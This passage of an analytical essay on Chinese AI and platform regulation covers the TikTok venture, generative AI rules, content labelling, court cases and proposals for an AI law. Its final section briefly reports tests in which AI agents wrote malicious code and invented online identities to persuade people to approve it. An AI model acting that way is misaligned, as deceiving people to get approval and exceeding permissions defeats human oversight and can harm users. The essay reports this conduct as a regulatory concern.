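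President Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcement while the two governments negotiated. In January 2026 a new joint venture took over the American app's data security, recommendation algorithm and content moderation. Oracle, Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each hold 15%, and ByteDance keeps 19.9%, just under the 20% at which the law would treat the venture as Chinese-controlled. The venture uses ByteDance's algorithm under licence and retrains it on American users' data. ByteDance also kept the advertising and shopping businesses. Its stake formally meets the ownership limit, but the law also forbids cooperation with ByteDance on running the algorithm, and a licence looks close to that.

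Wu and He were not discussing the TikTok dispute, but their theory of platforms, if extended to it, partly supports each side. If a platform is responsible for how it guides its users, a government has good reason to examine TikTok's recommendations, and China's regulator does examine Douyin's. But the American statute names ByteDance and TikTok, whereas Wu and He want the law to classify conduct, and it orders a sale without requiring proof that either company did anything wrong. The Justice Department's rule on bulk data is easier to defend under their theory because it depends on what a company sends and to whom.

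Anyone who faults the US government for acting against TikTok on suspicion should also ask for evidence in the Didi case, where the CAC imposed an enormous fine and kept its national security findings secret. The case against Didi was stronger in one respect, because the CAC published specific violations of users' privacy. But outsiders had to take the Chinese government's word on national security, as they largely had to take the US government's word on TikTok.

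## Rules for generative AI and the proposed AI law

Since 1 March 2022, China's provisions on recommendation algorithms have required Douyin to let users switch off personalised recommendations. Regulators later issued rules on deep synthesis (AI-made or altered media), generative AI and labelling. They had issued all four sets of rules by June 2025, when Wu, in Hefei, praised China's AI rule-making for its pragmatism and its concern for predictability. The rules support his claim about pragmatism better than the one about predictability.

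### Recommendation and deep synthesis

Under the recommendation provisions, a platform must either offer a feed that isn't based on the user's personal characteristics or give users a convenient way to turn recommendations off. It must also let users delete the tags used to target them. A service able to sway public opinion has to file details of its algorithm with the CAC within ten working days of launch. The article *算法推荐终于可关闭,中国规定开世界先河* ("Algorithmic recommendations can finally be turned off"), which the Washington think tank CSIS translated, describes the off switch as a world first but also discusses how hard the provisions may be to implement. An obvious difficulty is that platforms gain nothing by making the switch easy to find.

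In 2019, Wu and He wanted platforms to be responsible for how they guide what users exchange, and recommendation algorithms are the clearest example. The Deep Synthesis Provisions, in force since 10 January 2023, come even closer to what they wanted. A provider must review both what users put in and what the system produces, by technical means or by hand, without waiting for a complaint. If a tool edits someone's face or voice, the provider must also prompt the user to tell that person and get their separate consent. But the provider usually can't check whether the user has done so, and the user may only have to tick a box.

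### From the April draft to the Interim Measures

The CAC published a draft rule on generative AI on 11 April 2023, less than five months after the release of ChatGPT. The final text, the Interim Measures, came out three months later and was much milder.

| | April 2023 draft | Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing or using generative AI to serve the public in mainland China | Services offered to that public; other development and use exempt |
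| Training data | Provider must be able to guarantee that it is true and accurate | Provider must take effective measures to improve it |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Provider must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Unlawful output | Retrain within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop it, remove it, retrain and report it, with no fixed period for retraining |
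| Penalties | Fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan; regulators may end the service | Penalties in existing laws; otherwise warnings, orders to correct and suspension |

Kawashima Fujio (2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点* ("The balance between regulation and innovation in China's generative AI rules"), called this a sharp turn towards innovation. He also pointed out that the CAC published the draft alone, while seven bodies issued the final text. The other six included the state planning commission and the science ministry, whose job is to promote growth and research, so they probably pushed for a softer rule. The timing is also consistent with a turn towards innovation. Jia and Wang (2023) noted in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known* that the final text appeared a day after Premier Li Qiang had publicly encouraged the big technology companies.

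Duan Zhichao, Cai Kemeng and Jin Jin of Han Kun explained in July 2023 that the Interim Measures' exemption for systems not offered to the public spared developers much of the compliance work while they were building a model, and reassured companies that wanted to use generative AI in their own offices. But the exemption leaves a gap, because a system can affect people who never use it. If a bank's staff use a model to summarise loan applications, the bank is not offering the model to the public, so the Interim Measures do not help an applicant whose summary is wrong. The Personal Information Protection Law lets people refuse decisions made solely by automated means, but the bank can reply that an employee made the final decision.

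The accounting firm PwC listed the removal of the fines among the ways the final text was softer than the draft. The financial difference was small. The State Council generally limits fines created by a departmental rule to 100,000 yuan, so the draft had already set the highest fine it could, a small sum for a large AI company. Companies that breach the three data statutes still face penalties under those laws. The amended Cybersecurity Law now allows fines of up to 100 times the draft's maximum for providers that fail to stop banned content.

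Dropping the requirement to guarantee truth mattered far more. Language models produce text by predicting what is likely to come next, and nobody knew how to make one that was always accurate. The draft's standard was clear, but no company could have met it. Companies can meet the standard of "effective measures". The change was pragmatic, but it made the law less predictable because companies have to guess what an inspector or a judge will accept.

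A case that the Hangzhou Internet Court made public in January 2026 suggests how judges may apply it. A chatbot gave a user named Liang false information about a college campus and, when he objected, generated a promise of 100,000 yuan in compensation if the answer was wrong. Liang sued the company behind the chatbot. The court held that the promise did not bind the company, that the company had no duty to guarantee the accuracy of ordinary answers, and that it had taken reasonable steps, including warning users. Liang would have had a much better argument under the draft's wording.

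### Who produces a chatbot's answer

In February 2024 Wu Jia, a doctoral candidate at the same law school as Wu Shenkuo, spoke about the draft and final texts at an online forum. Beijing Normal University Law School's *Summary of the 24th Online Conference of the Qiyou Forum* (2024) reports that she described a change from regulating data to regulating behaviour. The draft was meant to make both the training data and the output truthful. In her reading, the final text focuses more on misconduct by users and separates responsibility for generating false information from responsibility for spreading it.

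Article 9 of the Interim Measures gives the provider the responsibilities of a producer of online content, so the provider answers for harmful text even if a user asked for it. The draft took the same approach. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, observed in 2023 that the draft put the burden of compliance on providers and that users who misused the service seemed to risk little more than losing access.

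This is a problem for Wu and He's division between platforms that guide exchanges and platforms that supply content. A chatbot company doesn't guide an exchange between users, because no other user uploaded the answer. Yet no employee wrote the answer either, and the model processes every prompt in the same way, much as Kuaibo's dispatch server applied one algorithm to every file. Under the test of purpose and initiative, responsibility would fall on the person who typed the prompt. That is sensible when somebody asks for a forged video of a politician, but not when somebody asks an innocent question about a neighbour and the model produces a libel that nobody intended. Article 9 avoids the difficulty by assigning responsibility directly. Wu and He objected to platform law that settled liability without first establishing who did what, but for generated text direct assignment seems to work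 better.

### One video and its labels

Suppose a woman in Wuhan uses an app to generate a video of a real metro station in a flood that never happened. Since 1 September 2025, the Labelling Measures have required the app's operator to mark such a video twice.

The first mark is a visible label. When the CAC announced the measures, China's state broadcaster explained that the label has to appear on the opening frame and in a suitable place around the player, and that the operator may add others in the middle or at the end. A mandatory national standard, GB 45438—2025, requires the label to contain "AI" or its Chinese equivalent together with a word for "generated" or "synthesised". Its characters must be at least 5% as high as the picture's shorter side, or 54 pixels on a phone video 1,080 pixels wide, and it must stay on screen for at least two seconds.

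The second mark is in the file's metadata, descriptive information stored with the file that viewers normally don't see. The operator records there that the content is synthetic, along with its own name or code and a number for this particular video.

The woman then posts the video on Douyin, which has to read the metadata. If the embedded label is there, Douyin tells viewers that the video is AI-generated. If the label is missing but the woman declares that she used AI, Douyin marks the video as possibly AI-generated. If she declares nothing but Douyin detects a visible label or other traces of synthesis, it marks the video as suspected of being AI-generated. In each case Douyin adds its own code and number to the metadata, so the file has a record of where it has been.

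Yu Yonghe, who heads the CAC's network technology bureau, published an account of the system in February 2026. According to Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*, Yu presented it as a way to establish what is AI-generated, who generated it and where it came from. Viewers mostly need to know what is AI-generated, while the other two are more useful to the authorities, who can give the app's operator the number and ask which customer made the video. The operator should be able to tell them, because the Deep Synthesis Provisions require users to register under their real identities.

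The labelling rules are weakest against people who want to deceive. The measures forbid anyone to remove or forge a label maliciously, but doing so takes no skill. If a friend of the woman films the screen with another phone after the opening frame and crops the edges, the copy has neither mark. The next platform then has to recognise the video as synthetic from the picture alone, and detectors miss some fakes. A person who runs a freely available model at home may produce content that never had a label. Viewers who are used to labels may then trust unlabelled synthetic content more than they would have before.

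Still, the system is a better automatic check than the fingerprints Wu and He proposed for Kuaibo, because a computer can read an embedded label on a video that nobody has reviewed. The label shows only where the video came from, so a platform still has to decide by other means whether a video of a fake flood is a joke or an illegal rumour.

### Article 20

All of these rules rank below statutes, but the amended Cybersecurity Law gives them some support. Its new Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research, building up training data and computing power, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article's second paragraph supports using AI to protect networks, which is similar to Wu and He's principle of using technology to govern technology.

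Article 20 places no duty on companies and carries no fine. It is useful mainly to drafters, who can now cite a clause on AI in a national law when they write the next rule. Companies would find it harder to argue that the national law never provided for AI supervision. But the wording is so broad that companies cannot tell from it what the next rule will require.

### Whether to write one law

The alternative is a comprehensive AI law. The State Council included a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but the 2025 plan referred only to advancing legislation for the healthy development of AI. By June 2026 the government had committed to doing more research on AI legislation and then drafting it, according to *中國人工智能立法* ("China's AI legislation"), an essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*. China has not enacted the law, and in November 2026 scholars were still debating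 what it should contain.

They have two well-known drafts to work from. A research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wrote the first, which appeared in English as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). It requires a permit to develop or provide any type of AI on a "negative list" and regulates other AI more lightly. Law professors from several universities, including Zhang Linghan and Yang Jianjun, wrote the second, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024). It specifies when developers, providers and users are liable for misuse. It also allows developers to train models on copyrighted works in most cases, which would address the complaint that Douyin's head of legal research made in Hefei.

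Wu and He's 2019 paper gives some support to each design. They wanted the law to classify conduct, and the scholars' draft is closer to that approach because it assigns liability by what each party did, while a negative list classifies products. But their main complaint was that the law acted too late, which supports the negative list, because permits are required before any harm occurs and liability is assigned afterward.

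Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan, Zhou Hui and colleagues (2024) debated the law in *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* ("An AI law: necessity and feasibility"). Wu was not one of the eight contributors. The journal's editors wrote that these proposals had made faster legislation the mainstream view among academics, although the law's aims and rules remained in dispute.

Wang Yi (2026), of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues that rules scattered over many statutes leave gaps and overlaps, and that one law built around trust would fix this. The essay in *Twenty-First Century* warns against basing a law on a list of feared risks, since AI systems differ so much in what they can do and where people use them. Wayne Wei Wang, Lingfeng Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China*, describe how regulation of self-driving cars and finance began with local pilots, followed by national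 standards. This is a reason not to rush an AI law, at least for industries that already have a regulator.

He Bo, who directs the internet law centre at a research academy under the industry ministry, thinks the basic framework is already in place. In an interview by Yuan Jiawei and Zhao Peng (2026), *AI自作主张，未经授权行为频发，专访中国信通院何波* ("AI acts on its own"), he said that the main task was to make the existing rules work. For labels this is right, since a new law wouldn't stop people from cropping them out of videos. But better enforcement can't give the regulator powers it lacks. Chinese law does not let a ministry create a new type of permit by departmental rule, so a licensing system like the Model Law's needs at least an administrative regulation. Large fines also need a rule that ranks above a departmental one.

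Compensation also depends on legislation. In Liang's case, the Hangzhou court treated the chatbot as a service, so Liang had to show that the company was at fault. At a Beijing seminar that the Beijing News reported on 4 November 2026, Pan Weijiang, dean of law at Beihang University, proposed basing AI legislation on product liability and grades of risk. Under China's existing product law, a producer is liable for harm caused by a defect even if it was not at fault. Liang might still have lost under that rule, because a court would have to decide whether a wrong answer is a defect, but the company's precautions would have counted for less.

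At the same seminar, Yu Fei, a vice-president of China University of Political Science and Law, called for systematic legislation to spare companies the extra costs of scattered rules, inconsistent standards and unclear responsibility. Yu's proposal partly conflicts with Wu's praise in Hefei. Rule-makers can care about predictability without achieving it, but there would be little need for the proposal if the rules were already predictable.

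### Protection for the public

Angela Zhang (2024) argues that China's recent measures on AI offer the public little protection and serve mainly to signal support for the industry and coordinate its growth. She thinks this leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over European and American ones, but that regulation could fall behind and lead to accidents.

The history of the Interim Measures supports her, since nearly every change from the draft favoured companies and left the bank's loan applicant worse off. The order of aims in the recommendation provisions also supports her. The first article of AGORA's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, an English text from a database of AI laws, lists socialist values, national security and the public interest before the rights of citizens.

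Her argument is weaker on the rules about specific uses. The off switch, the consent rule for faces and the labels all give people some protection. In April 2026, two years after she wrote, the CAC and four other agencies issued measures on AI companions, chatbots that imitate a friend or lover. According to the University of Cologne's law blog, the measures are the first regulation in the world dedicated to such services, and they treat emotional dependence as a separate risk. It is hard to see how that rule benefits the industry.

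Wu and He's paper predates all of this, but they broadly accepted that platforms owe a venue manager's duty of care. That duty could answer part of Zhang's objection, because users can themselves enforce a duty owed to them. The Guangzhou Internet Court reasoned similarly in a February 2024 case about an AI image service that had produced pictures of the Japanese character Ultraman. The court found that the service had not taken reasonable care, partly because it lacked a complaints channel and labels, and awarded the rights holder 10,000 yuan. It used duties written for regulators to decide a private claim. But the claimant was a business with lawyers, and an award of that size would not cover the legal costs of many other claimants.

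### Human control

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, and in these rules it mostly concerns banned content, personal data and the stability of the state. An AI system that acts against its operator's wishes is a different kind of danger. Yuan and Zhao began their interview with an example of this, which the UK AI Security Institute disclosed in August 2026. In tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI, AI agents had written malicious code and invented online identities to persuade people to approve it. The Interim Measures cover services that generate text, images and other content for the public. If a company offered such an agent in China, the measures would apply to the messages it sends, but they have no provision aimed at what it does without permission.

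China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, calls on developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control. The initiative is a diplomatic statement and binds no company. Regulators could make human control a duty under Article 20, which refers to risk monitoring and safety supervision. Under the Model Law's negative list, they could also refuse a permit to a developer that could not show how it would keep control.
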